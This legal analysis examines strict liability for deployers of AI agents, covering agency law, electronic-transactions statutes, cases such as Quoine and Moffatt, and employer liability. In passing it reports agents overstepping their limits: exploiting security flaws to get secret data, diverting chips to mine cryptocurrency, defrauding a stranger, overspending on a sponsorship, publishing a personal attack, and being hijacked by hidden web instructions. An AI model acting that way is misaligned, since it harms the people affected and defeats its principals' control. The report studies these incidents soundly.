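# Strict liability for the deployers of AI agents as a barrier to AI-held wealth

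## What is the proposal, and what would it be a barrier to?

Strict deployer liability is a proposed legal rule for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as buying, contracting or moving money without a person approving each one. An agent's deployer is the person or firm that sets it to work and gives it access to accounts or property. (The deployer is often a different party from the developer, the firm that built the agent's underlying model.) The rule would make the deployer fully liable for the agent's contracts, its debts and any damage it causes, even if the deployer had been perfectly careful. People who favour such rules mostly want victims to be compensated and companies to be more cautious. But the rule might also limit one lawful way for AI systems to gain control of wealth, because people who are liable for everything their agents do may hesitate to entrust them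 with money.

### Wealth without theft

An AI system could become rich in the relevant sense without stealing anything. People could hand it assets because it trades, hires and invests well, then hand it more as the returns accumulate. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents will tend to accumulate resources, because any agent with goals needs some, if only computing power, and will find it useful to acquire more.

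The steps along this route are ordinary business activities. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a scenario in which agents run a startup. They negotiate a licence with a patent or copyright holder, sign a non-disclosure agreement, buy data, and sue the provider if the data never arrives. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) covers a later stage, in which AI systems earn enough to pay for their own operation with no human involved, and notes that users have already started trying agents for trading and freelance work.

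Under American law, software cannot own anything. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), drawing on an analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, reports that an AI wallet cannot own property, take on legal obligations or bear liability. This settles who has legal title to an asset, but does not settle who has effective control, meaning the power to decide what happens to it.

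Suppose a manufacturer keeps $40 million in cash and short-term bonds. It gives an AI agent the bank log-ins and tells it to keep suppliers paid and earn a decent return. The agent picks the banks, buys and sells the bonds, pays some suppliers early for a discount, and borrows for a week when cash runs short. A finance director receives a monthly summary but doesn't read it. The manufacturer legally owns the money, but it is AI-held wealth, meaning assets whose use an AI system decides in practice, whoever legally owns them.

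The example is an imperfect case of AI-held wealth. The agent controls how the money is used, but the profits still go to the manufacturer, and the director could cancel the log-ins tomorrow. However, the power to cancel does little if nobody is monitoring the agent, and it gets harder to use once the firm's staff no longer know how to run the treasury without the agent. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026), which considers a man who wants to entrust his intellectual property or his charity to an AI system, warns that the line between managing another's property and holding one's own can disappear quickly in practice. It disappears in the manufacturer's case because the firm gave an agent assets and the power to make contracts, and no person reviews its decisions before they take effect.

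### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

Millions of people now have an agent that can shop. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT that can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. At first only subscribers paying $100 a month could use them, but on 2 December OpenAI opened them to its $20 plan and to users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta's rival agent, Muse, launched on 8 September, and within six weeks more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. A quarter of them use it daily, mostly for shopping, and the average purchase exceeds $200 (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). In the first week Meta had to ask its payment processor, Stripe, to raise credit limits.

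*Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that most consumers say they do not trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Both this and the figures above can be true, since 10 million is a small share of two countries' adults. Still, stated distrust seems unlikely to stop many people from delegating purchases to AI if the product is convenient.

Some of this spending is still supervised. OpenAI's agents pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November and runs a security check on every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and that OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. Purchases still needed the user's approval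 when Wallet reached the $20 plan in December, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026). So a Dot paying through Wallet does not yet hold anyone's wealth. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) thinks this safeguard will not last and should not, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase only makes checkout faster.

Other agents already make payments without asking for approval. A developer loads a digital wallet with stablecoins (cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar), and the agent spends them on data, computing power or software tools as it works. Many of these payments run through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service as part of requesting it. Software had made about 1,500 x402 payments on Base, one of the blockchains that carry them, by the middle of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 the total had passed 138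 million, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment has fallen from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes.

The money involved is tiny. More than 87% of those payments were for less than ten cents. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, counted $52.7 million in payments across three blockchains since May 2025, averaging about 26 cents each. He then excluded roughly half of that total as wallets paying themselves or other suspicious flows. He estimated that 0.6% to 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million came from AI agents rather than simple scripts, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. He concedes that his test may miss agents that repeatedly pay a single service. He also observes that owners may declare which agent addresses are theirs, but most do not. This matters more for liability, because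 a rule that makes the deployer pay works only if creditors can find the deployer.

By late 2026, OpenAI's shopping agents made purchases under human supervision, while unsupervised agents mostly spent small amounts. The manufacturer's treasury involves both large sums and no review. PYMNTS reports that businesses are experimenting with AI systems that pay invoices, rebalance portfolios and execute trades, which moves toward this kind of delegation. A rule adopted now would mainly affect delegation that hasn't happened yet.

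### The rule in three limbs

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce. A debt is a sum that one party owes another, such as a loan or an unpaid bill. A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can claim money, such as driving a van into a shop window. In most tort cases the victim must prove negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability removes that requirement, so a defendant can be liable however careful they were.

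Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed, as when an employer pays for an employee's bad driving. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that it rests on the relationship between the two and applies when the wrongdoer acted within the bounds of the job. Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose no more than they invested in it.

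Strict deployer liability then has three limbs:

1. **Contracts.** Every contract that the agent makes binds the deployer, even one beyond the authority that the deployer gave it. If the manufacturer told its agent to manage cash and the agent signs a ten-year warehouse lease, the manufacturer has a warehouse.
2. **Debts.** Creditors can collect from all the deployer's assets. Someone who puts $500 in an agent's wallet has not capped the possible loss at $500.
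3. **Torts.** The agent's wrongs count as the deployer's own, without proof of fault. If the agent breaks into a customer's server while chasing an unpaid invoice, the manufacturer pays for the damage, however good its precautions were.

Current law does not go this far. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares legal systems and reports that European law binds the deployer to what the agent does within its configured scope, while American law treats similar questions by analogy with human agents and depends closely on the facts. Tort claims generally depend on fault in the European Union, the United States and India. Europe's new product liability directive imposes strict liability for defective software, but product liability is aimed at makers and suppliers, and a firm that only deploys an agent is usually neither.

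### From liability to wealth

A direct ban on AI ownership would prevent an AI system from legally owning anything, but it would not affect the manufacturer's treasury. Strict deployer liability would raise the expected cost of letting an agent manage assets unsupervised, without forbidding it, and would work only to the extent that this cost changes what people do.

Suppose that hiring a person to review the treasury agent's decisions would cost $80,000 a year. Review would prevent a $5 million loss to outsiders that otherwise has a 2% chance of happening each year, which is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A manufacturer that must bear all of that loss saves money by hiring the reviewer. If the law leaves half the loss with the victims, the manufacturer's expected share is $50,000, and it saves money by letting the agent run without review.

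To get from there to less AI-held wealth, four things have to hold.

1. **The loss reaches the deployer.** This turns on whom courts hold to an agent's contracts and debts, and on who pays when an agent harms a stranger.
2. **The loss stays there.** A backer might put a company without assets between himself and the agent. Insurance, minimum capital or liability for the company's owners might then be needed to close the gap.
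3. **The deployer responds by supervising or withholding.** He could also treat the occasional judgment as a cost of business and carry on as before.
4. **Supervision or withholding takes control away from AI systems.** An employee who approves every payment without reading it changes the legal form and little else.

A rival approach would let AI-run entities hold assets and use them to pay for harm they cause, instead of holding the deployer liable.

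### Who has argued for it

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, is the fullest recent statement of something like the third limb. It responded to OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had exploited previously unknown security flaws to get secret information from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The post proposes that anyone who deploys a model be liable for its actions, under both criminal and civil law, as if the deployer had taken them. Where liability depends on intent, courts would consider whether the AI system had it. The proposal does not address wealth. Its stated aim is to make AI companies invest in safeguards and in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, on the theory that regulation works best when it gives full responsibility to the single party most able to prevent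 the harm.

Commenters debated the analogy. One thought farm animals were the natural comparison, because their owner pays for the damage they do, whatever he intended. Another gave the example of a parked delivery truck that rolls down a hill, where the company pays only if somebody forgot the brake or skimped on maintenance, and saw no reason to treat AI differently. Several objected to the criminal liability, since nobody treats a dog's owner as having bitten the victim himself. Another pointed out that the proposal is for strict liability and shouldn't be called "no-fault", which usually means a central fund that compensates victims, as in New Zealand. A commenter also made the best argument for strict liability. Under negligence, a company that studies its model's risks and deploys it anyway has produced evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to study them, and strict liability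 removes that incentive.

Others have argued for parts of the rule on different grounds. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that courts should treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody understands as an abnormally dangerous activity, which already carries strict liability, but it would apply this to developers. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) argues that bots cannot consent to act for anyone and so are mere tools, whose acts are the deployer's own, much as a builder answers for what his hammer hits. This supports the contract limb but helps less with torts, because a careful builder whose hammer head flies off may still have a defence to a negligence claim. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios's *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current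 law. If he is right, and courts take the same view of deployers, the third limb would need legislation.

The proposals also differ over who the deployer is, which affects who has a reason to limit an agent's access to money. In the LessWrong post, the deployer is whoever runs the model, so Anthropic is liable for Claude even on hardware rented from Google. If a user makes an innocent request and the model commits a crime in carrying it out, the company is liable and the user is not. Under the three-limb rule, the deployer is the person who sets the agent to work and connects the bank account. That would give a Dots user a reason to keep her savings out of the agent's reach. The LessWrong version would give her no new reason to do so, and OpenAI would be the one under pressure. It could respond by keeping the fingerprint check.

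## Who is bound when an AI agent makes a contract or runs up a debt?

Current law already holds deployers to most of the contracts their AI agents make. A court could reach that result by treating the AI agent like a human representative or like a piece of office equipment. The limits on the agent's authority matter much more under the first approach. Legislatures have mostly taken the second.

### How a human agent binds someone else

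Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. American courts often take it from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a summary of case law that is not binding but that judges tend to follow. The *Restatement* defines agency as a relationship between two people. The principal agrees that the agent will act on his behalf and under his control, and the agent agrees to do so. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that what computer scientists call an agent matches only part of this legal concept.

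An agent has actual authority to do what he reasonably believes the principal wants, judging by what the principal has said and done. This includes the steps the job requires, such as buying petrol on a delivery run. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), a teaching text, gives the example of an assistant who is handed five dollars and asked to get coffee, but charges a $12,000 espresso machine to the boss's account. The assistant probably had no actual authority to do so. But instructions to AI agents are often much looser than that. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) discusses a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It is hard to say which purchases that instruction would rule out.

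Apparent authority protects outsiders who reasonably believe, because of something the principal did, that an agent has authority. The agent's own assurances don't count. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, by Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's lead drafter, gives one example where apparent authority existed and one where it didn't. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), Edison's company sent a man to hire singers for recitals that would show off its records, and told him to promise them payment only out of each recital's revenue. He promised unconditional fees, as was normal in the music business, and the company had to honour them. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man with a Recovery Express email address bought scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The company had given him the address but didn't employ him. The court held that an address was not enough, since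 otherwise a night watchman with company email could sign the same contracts as the president.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. He is then bound as if he had authorised it from the start. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *4.7 Ratification*, requires a conscious decision made with full knowledge of the relevant events, though keeping the benefits of a deal can be evidence of that decision. DeMott's *Ratification* compares the power to an option, because the principal can watch the market before deciding whether to take the deal, while the other side believes it has a contract and turns down alternatives.

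That option could be worth a lot to someone with an AI agent. A firm could set a low limit on the agent's authority, let the agent exceed it a thousand times, then adopt the contracts that turned out well and disown the rest. This would give the firm a strong incentive to leave the agent unsupervised. A rule that binds the deployer to the agent's contracts from the start would remove that option.

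Apparent authority can't help an outsider who doesn't know that there is a principal, because a hidden principal has done nothing to make him believe the agent has authority. Under a separate rule in the Restatement, a hidden principal may not rely on secret instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would have expected if the principal had been known. The classic case is the English decision *Watteau v Fenwick* (1893). The owners of a pub had forbidden its manager to buy cigars. He bought some on credit from a seller who thought the pub was his, and the owners had to pay. Someone who sells to an anonymous crypto wallet is in much the same position as the cigar seller, except that he may never discover who the owner is.

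If none of these doctrines applies, the principal isn't bound. Trans-Lex's *Agent acting without or outside his authority* lists the same result among the general principles of international commercial law. The outsider may still have a claim against the agent personally. Ham explains in *Breach of Warranty of Authority* that anyone who claims to contract for another person implicitly guarantees that he has the authority to do so. But an AI agent owns nothing, so the outsider couldn't collect on its guarantee.

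### Software as equipment

Strictly speaking, these doctrines don't apply to AI agents. DeMott writes that principal and agent must both be persons, a category that includes companies and governments, and that a program is not a person because it cannot hold rights or owe duties. In her view, an "electronic agent" is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

Treating the software as a tool rather than an agent leaves the user more exposed, because a tool has no authority to exceed. An employer can escape liability for an employee who acts for his own purposes outside the job, which lawyers call a frolic of his own. DeMott argues that a malfunctioning program is never on a frolic. If it does something that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user is in the same legal position as if his fax machine had malfunctioned.

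American statutes build on the same idea. Every state except New York has adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 of the Act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. Contract law normally requires an intention to be bound, and under the official comment that intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which under the comment includes the acts of the person's electronic agent.

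A deployer who wants to avoid being bound has two arguments. The comment's example of attribution is a computer that orders stock "within particular parameters", so he could argue that an order outside those parameters was not his act. He could also point out that the commissioners foresaw programs that learn from experience and write their own instructions, and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent in light of such programs. Neither argument looks strong. The introductory note says that the actions of machines that people program and use will bind the user "regardless of whether human review of a particular transaction has occurred". And a court that reconsidered the definition might just as easily confirm that it covers learning programs.

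The Act also gives individuals more protection against mistakes than it gives the users of programs. An individual who mistypes an order while dealing with someone else's program can cancel it if the program gave him no chance to correct the error. He has to report the error promptly, return what he received, and not have benefited from it. The program's user has no matching right. Unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error, a mistake by the program falls under the ordinary law of mistake, which seldom lets a party out of a contract when only he was mistaken. He generally has to show that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, and he gets no relief if he took the risk of being wrong.

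The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 applies to interstate and foreign commerce, including New York's. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* (2004), nobody can challenge a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable, so that depends on state law.

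The newest general rules are in the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt, approved it in July 2024 and later published it with a guide. The Model Law binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unlike the American statutes, it expressly covers systems that behave unpredictably.

Article 7 of the Model Law lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising outcome alone doesn't change this. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, as well as at the contract's purpose and the customs of the trade. The person bound may not be the company that operates the software. If someone's Dot buys a sofa,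 she would normally be the buyer, not OpenAI, although she might have a separate claim against OpenAI if the Dot was badly made.

Under article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the deployer didn't expect it. A deployer who knows that his agent is erratic could therefore lose this protection even against a seller who noticed the error, because the deployer could have expected such an error. He would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which article 8 leaves in place. The guide starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces.

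European work is at an earlier stage. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft clauses that firms could put in their own contracts. It was prepared for the European Law Institute, a private body of lawyers and academics. The institute adopted model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025 but had not adopted the business terms when the draft appeared in May 2026.

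### An absurd price and a chatbot's promise

The best-known case on a bad bargain made by software is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software. B2C2's programmer had set the software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin each whenever it had too little market data to calculate a price. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the price data. The platform then automatically closed out some customers' loans by buying ether for them from B2C2, whose offers were the ones available, at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said that completed trades were final, and B2C2 sued.

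Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, because its customers would never have knowingly agreed to such a price. Four of the five judges rejected this, as Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports. A deterministic program does only what its programmer told it to, so they looked at what the programmer knew. The test was whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of that mistake. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that the court considered his knowledge from the time of programming until the contract was formed, whereas the trial judge had considered it only up to the writing of the software. The programmer had picked the price as a safeguard,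 and the majority found no such knowledge. Quoine was in breach of contract despite what RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* (2021) calls a catastrophic error in its software's logic. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades, and would have let Quoine undo them.

*Quoine* makes it hard to escape an automated contract, but its reasoning is hard to apply to AI agents. B2C2's programmer chose the price himself, whereas neither an AI agent's developer nor a user who tells it to "get a good deal on timber" has chosen anything so specific. If courts kept asking what the humans knew, they would usually find that the humans knew nothing, and the contract would stand. Lord Mance's approach suits AI agents better because it doesn't require a programmer who had the trade in mind.

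The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned advice from a chatbot, not a trade like the one in *Quoine*. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website said that a customer who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page it linked to said that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 in Canadian dollars and asked for a partial refund. Air Canada offered him only a $200 coupon.

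Air Canada told the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, that the airline was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

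In *Moffatt*, Rivers awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, after finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract, and a more careful airline might have won. The decision is therefore narrower than people sometimes suggest when they cite it as making companies liable for whatever their AI systems say. Small-claims decisions like this one also don't bind other courts. *Moffatt* does show that a tribunal is likely to have little patience with a company that blames its own software.

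### When the money has already gone

Contract law decides whether a buyer owes a seller, but other rules decide whether a bank or its customer bears the loss from a disputed payment. In the United States, a consumer is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised credit card use. Use counts as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. For debit cards and bank transfers, the limit also starts at $50 but rises if the customer is slow to report the problem. This limit does not cover payments made by someone to whom the customer gave her card or log-in, unless she has already told the bank that this person may no longer use it.

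These rules date from the 1970s and refer to persons. If an AI agent is its user's tool, a payment it makes is her own payment and the limits don't apply. If a court treated the agent like a person, the limits probably still wouldn't apply, because she gave it the card. Either way, she probably bears the loss when the agent buys twelve lamps instead of two, unless the shop takes them back.

A hijacked agent is a harder case. If hidden instructions on a web page lead the agent to send $900 to a thief, the customer will say the thief made the payment. The bank will say she gave her log-in to software that did what the thief wanted. The wording of the rules supports both arguments. Under European law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and a payer who was neither fraudulent nor grossly negligent generally bears at most €50 when someone misuses her card or log-in. Here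 too, it isn't obvious whether a general instruction to an agent counts as consent to each payment that follows. OpenAI's wallet avoids the problem for now, because the user still approves every purchase.

Businesses get less protection. Under the American rules on wire transfers, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can usually make the customer bear the loss from an unauthorised payment. The customer can shift the loss back by proving that the order came neither from anyone it had entrusted with payments nor from anyone who got access through a source it controlled. The manufacturer that gave its treasury agent the bank log-ins would struggle to prove that, so the loss already falls on deployers of this kind.

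### A $180,000 contract

A furniture maker tells its AI procurement agent to sign nothing worth more than $50,000. The agent signs a contract for $180,000 of timber. The furniture maker refuses delivery, and the seller resells the timber for $150,000. If the contract binds, the furniture maker owes about $30,000, plus the seller's extra costs. The result depends on what the seller knew and which rules apply:

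| | Agency law, as if the buyer were human | Electronic-transactions statutes | Strict deployer liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows the limit** | Not bound, unless the furniture maker ratifies | Probably not bound | Bound |
| **Seller does not know the limit** | Bound if the furniture maker's own conduct made the authority look real | Very probably bound | Bound |

Under agency law, a seller who knows can't reasonably believe that the agent had authority, and the agent had no actual authority. The furniture maker would therefore be bound only if it ratified the deal, for example by learning the facts and keeping the timber anyway. If the seller doesn't know, the outcome depends on how the furniture maker presented its agent. A company that introduces the agent to suppliers as its buyer, in a trade where $180,000 orders are common, is in Edison's position. If the seller had only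 a message from a company email address, he looks more like the seller of the railcars.

Under the statutes, the order is the furniture maker's own act in both cases, and the $50,000 limit matters only as evidence of a mistake. A seller who knew the limit had reason to know that the order was a mistake, and contract law generally doesn't let people accept an offer they know the other side didn't mean to make. A seller who had no reason to suspect a mistake can hold the furniture maker to the deal. The furniture maker might not even have made a mistake in the legal sense, since it was wrong about how its agent would behave and not about any term of the contract.

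Now suppose the seller uses an AI agent too. The $50,000 limit appears in a data file that the seller's agent processed, but no human at the seller has seen it. Agency law normally treats a human agent's knowledge as his principal's, but a tool doesn't know anything. A court that asked only what people knew, as the majority did in *Quoine*, might conclude that the seller was innocent. As more companies buy and sell through agents, fewer sellers may count as knowing about such limits.

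Strict deployer liability binds the furniture maker in every version of the example, because its rule for contracts makes no exception for what the seller knew. That is hard to defend when the seller saw the limit and signed anyway.

### What the contract and debt limbs would add

Strict liability for an agent's contracts would therefore change the result for sellers who knew the limit on the agent's authority. It would also change the result for sellers who had no good reason to believe the agent had authority, if the court reasoned by analogy with human agents. Finally, it would end disputes over whether a learning program is still an electronic agent and whether its odd behaviour counts as a mistake. Such disputes can help a deployer who wants to avoid paying, but they don't arise in most ordinary contracts.

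Strict liability for debts would add even less. If an agent borrows $20,000 and the loan binds the deployer, the lender can already pursue all the deployer's assets. Roman law let a master limit his liability to a fund he had set aside for a slave to trade with. A deployer who wants the same limit today has to form a company or persuade the lender to accept repayment from the agent's wallet alone. Strict liability would matter if it overrode that kind of agreement, but it isn't clear why it should, since the lender can charge for the risk. Many payments by agents, such as those made through x402, create no debt because the agent pays on the spot.

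These two parts are unlikely to do much on their own to keep wealth out of AI systems' control. Millions of people already let Meta's Muse shop for them under rules that probably bind them to what it buys. Their purchases are small, and most have probably never read the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, so a company with $40 million at stake might be more cautious. But its lawyers would already be telling it that it is bound by the agent's contracts.

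The contract limb would also discourage sellers from checking suspicious orders. A seller who receives an unusually large order today has a reason to call the buyer, because he might not get paid if the agent lacked authority. If every contract binds the deployer, he gains nothing by calling and could lose the sale. He might even design his website to coax buyers' agents past their limits. Yet the seller is sometimes best placed to notice a problem. A timber merchant, for example, knows that a four-person workshop doesn't normally order $180,000 of oak.

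Supporters can reply that the deployer can take precautions more easily than sellers can. He can build the limit into the payment account or the signing software so that the agent can't exceed it, whereas sellers would have to verify the authority of thousands of unfamiliar agents, often in seconds. Kolt doubts that monitoring will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret, but a spending cap works even if nobody understands the decisions. The reply is convincing for price limits but weaker for an instruction such as "don't agree to unusual terms", which is much harder to turn into a cap.

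It also doesn't justify paying a seller who knew of the agent's limit. If sellers who knew, or plainly should have known, were exempted, sellers would still have a reason to telephone when an order looks wrong, and deployers would have a reason to publish their agents' limits in a form that other software can read. The loss of deterrence would be small, because a deployer can't count on sellers knowing what he told his agent. With that exemption, though, the contract limb would be very close to what the electronic-transactions statutes and the law of mistake already provide.

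## Who pays when an AI agent harms a stranger?

A stranger injured by an AI agent has no contract to sue on, so he needs a tort claim. As of December 2026, he will usually win one against the agent's deployer only if he can prove that the deployer was careless. Employers, by contrast, must pay for their employees' torts even if they hired, trained and supervised them perfectly. If courts treated AI agents as employees, much of the tort part of strict deployer liability would follow without a new statute. Scholars disagree about whether the comparison works.

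### How an employer becomes liable

Respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer", makes employers pay for their employees' torts. The victim must show that the wrongdoer was an employee and committed a tort within the scope of his employment.

Whether someone is an employee depends mainly on control. Under the *Restatement of Agency*, an employee is someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, how he does the work. An independent contractor promises a result and chooses his own methods. A shop that hires a removal firm therefore doesn't normally pay when the firm's van hits a cyclist. The shop may have to pay, for example, if it carelessly chose an incompetent firm or if the work was unusually dangerous.

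An employee acts within the scope of his employment when he does work his employer assigned, or anything else under the employer's control. He is outside it when he acts independently, with no intention of serving the employer. A delivery driver who stops for coffee is still within the scope of his employment, and so is one who speeds after his boss told him not to. If a driver takes the van to the seaside for the weekend and hits someone there, the employer probably doesn't pay. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, lists three situations in which an employer is liable even for a deliberate wrong: the employer authorised it, it arose naturally from the job, or the employee was trying to serve the employer.

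Some courts care less about what the employee was trying to do. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard sailor returning from shore leave turned wheels on the wall of the dry dock that held his ship. This let in water, the ship slid off its blocks, and the dock partly sank. Although the sailor wasn't serving the government in any way, a federal appeals court made it pay, because damage by sailors going to and from their ship is a risk of running ships.

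The employee remains liable too, so the victim can sue either of them. An employer who pays can in principle recover the money from the employee, but few employees have enough to make this worthwhile.

### Lior's case for the comparison

Lior thinks respondeat superior suits AI agents better than the alternatives. If an AI agent were treated as a product, the victim would have to prove that it was defective. Manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, are rare in software. To prove a design defect, the victim must show that a reasonable and safer design was available, which is hard when nobody can explain why the system acted as it did. The maker can easily satisfy its duty to warn by attaching a long list of possible mishaps. Lior would still let victims bring a product claim alongside one under respondeat superior if they can prove it.

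Animals are a more tempting comparison because they too are unpredictable, but Lior doubts that anyone could sort AI systems into dangerous and ordinary kinds, as the law does with animals. The owner of a tiger pays for the harm tigers typically do, while the owner of a dog traditionally pays without fault only if he knew it was dangerous. Lior adds that animals have needs of their own, whereas people build AI systems to serve human purposes.

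A European Parliament report suggested a third possibility, making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea. Lior regards AI systems as judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay damages, so a ruling against one would compensate nobody. She also expects that giving AI systems legal duties would eventually lead to giving them legal rights.

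She argues that in each comparison, a human is liable for something that can't pay for itself, and that agency law already has rules for this. She doesn't claim that AI systems closely resemble employees, and she would keep strict liability even if courts rejected the comparison.

Her rule differs from strict deployer liability because the principal isn't always the deployer. She would decide case by case, treating whoever was best able to monitor, supervise and guide the agent as the principal. If a shopping centre's security robot runs over a small child, the shopping centre is probably the principal. If the robot's designer knew of the fault and failed to update the software, the designer is a principal as well, and the family could recover the whole sum from either. If a hacker took over the robot, she would usually treat the designer or manufacturer as the principal, since an owner can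 do little to prevent hacking.

OpenAI can retrain a Dot, restrict its tools and watch for trouble, while a user who gives it access to her money can mostly just instruct it and disconnect her accounts. Under Lior's test, OpenAI might well be the principal, in which case the user would have no more reason for caution than under the LessWrong proposal. Lior expects responsibility to move from makers towards owners and operators as agents become more common, but using an agent every day doesn't necessarily give a consumer any control over how it works.

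### When does an AI agent leave its job?

Lior argues that an AI agent works for its principal whenever it is switched on, while a human employee has time off. The agent has no interests of its own, and its typical failing is excessive loyalty, which could lead it to do something extreme to finish a task. She concludes that nothing an AI agent does can fall outside the principal's liability. DeMott, who compared software to a typewriter, reached much the same result from the opposite premise, that software isn't legally an agent.

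This claim was easier to accept in 2020. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a Singapore government agency, mentions an agent that began diverting computer chips to mine cryptocurrency. It is hard to tell whose purpose the mining served, since the agent had no personal life outside its work but wasn't taking its assigned task too far either.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives the example of a user who sends an agent to buy party supplies online. Along the way, the agent starts an unrelated conversation with someone and defrauds him. If the fraud had been part of getting the supplies, a court could plausibly place it within the scope of employment. Because it wasn't, Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to stretch the doctrine a long way to cover it.

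Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would make the whole inquiry depend on such departures. He sorts human dealings with AI systems into three kinds:

- **Tool use.** The person controls each step, as with a search engine. Ordinary product law applies.
- **Joint planning.** The person sets the goal and the agent works out how to reach it, or the agent proposes a plan and the person carries it out. Courts would borrow from the law on independent contractors, professional malpractice and careless misstatements.
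- **Autonomous drift.** The agent changes its own intermediate goals, or starts doing things without checking with anyone. Courts would treat this like an employee's departure from the job, alongside strict product liability.

In one of his examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While the man slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He had authorised it to arrange access but not to spend that much. In another case, a programmer turned down a coding agent's contribution to his software project, and the agent published a personal attack on him. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, respond to activity on the site and write a blog, and hadn't read the post before it went out.

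Yao wants courts to use the interaction log to find the point at which the agent left its task. That would help, because one incident can include several kinds of behaviour. The blogging agent began with a job from its operator, and a court would have to decide whether the attack was still part of that job. But the court can't tell from a log how broad the job was, and almost anything might count as part of a loosely described task. The deployer or the developer is also likely to hold the log, so the victim may need a court order to see it.

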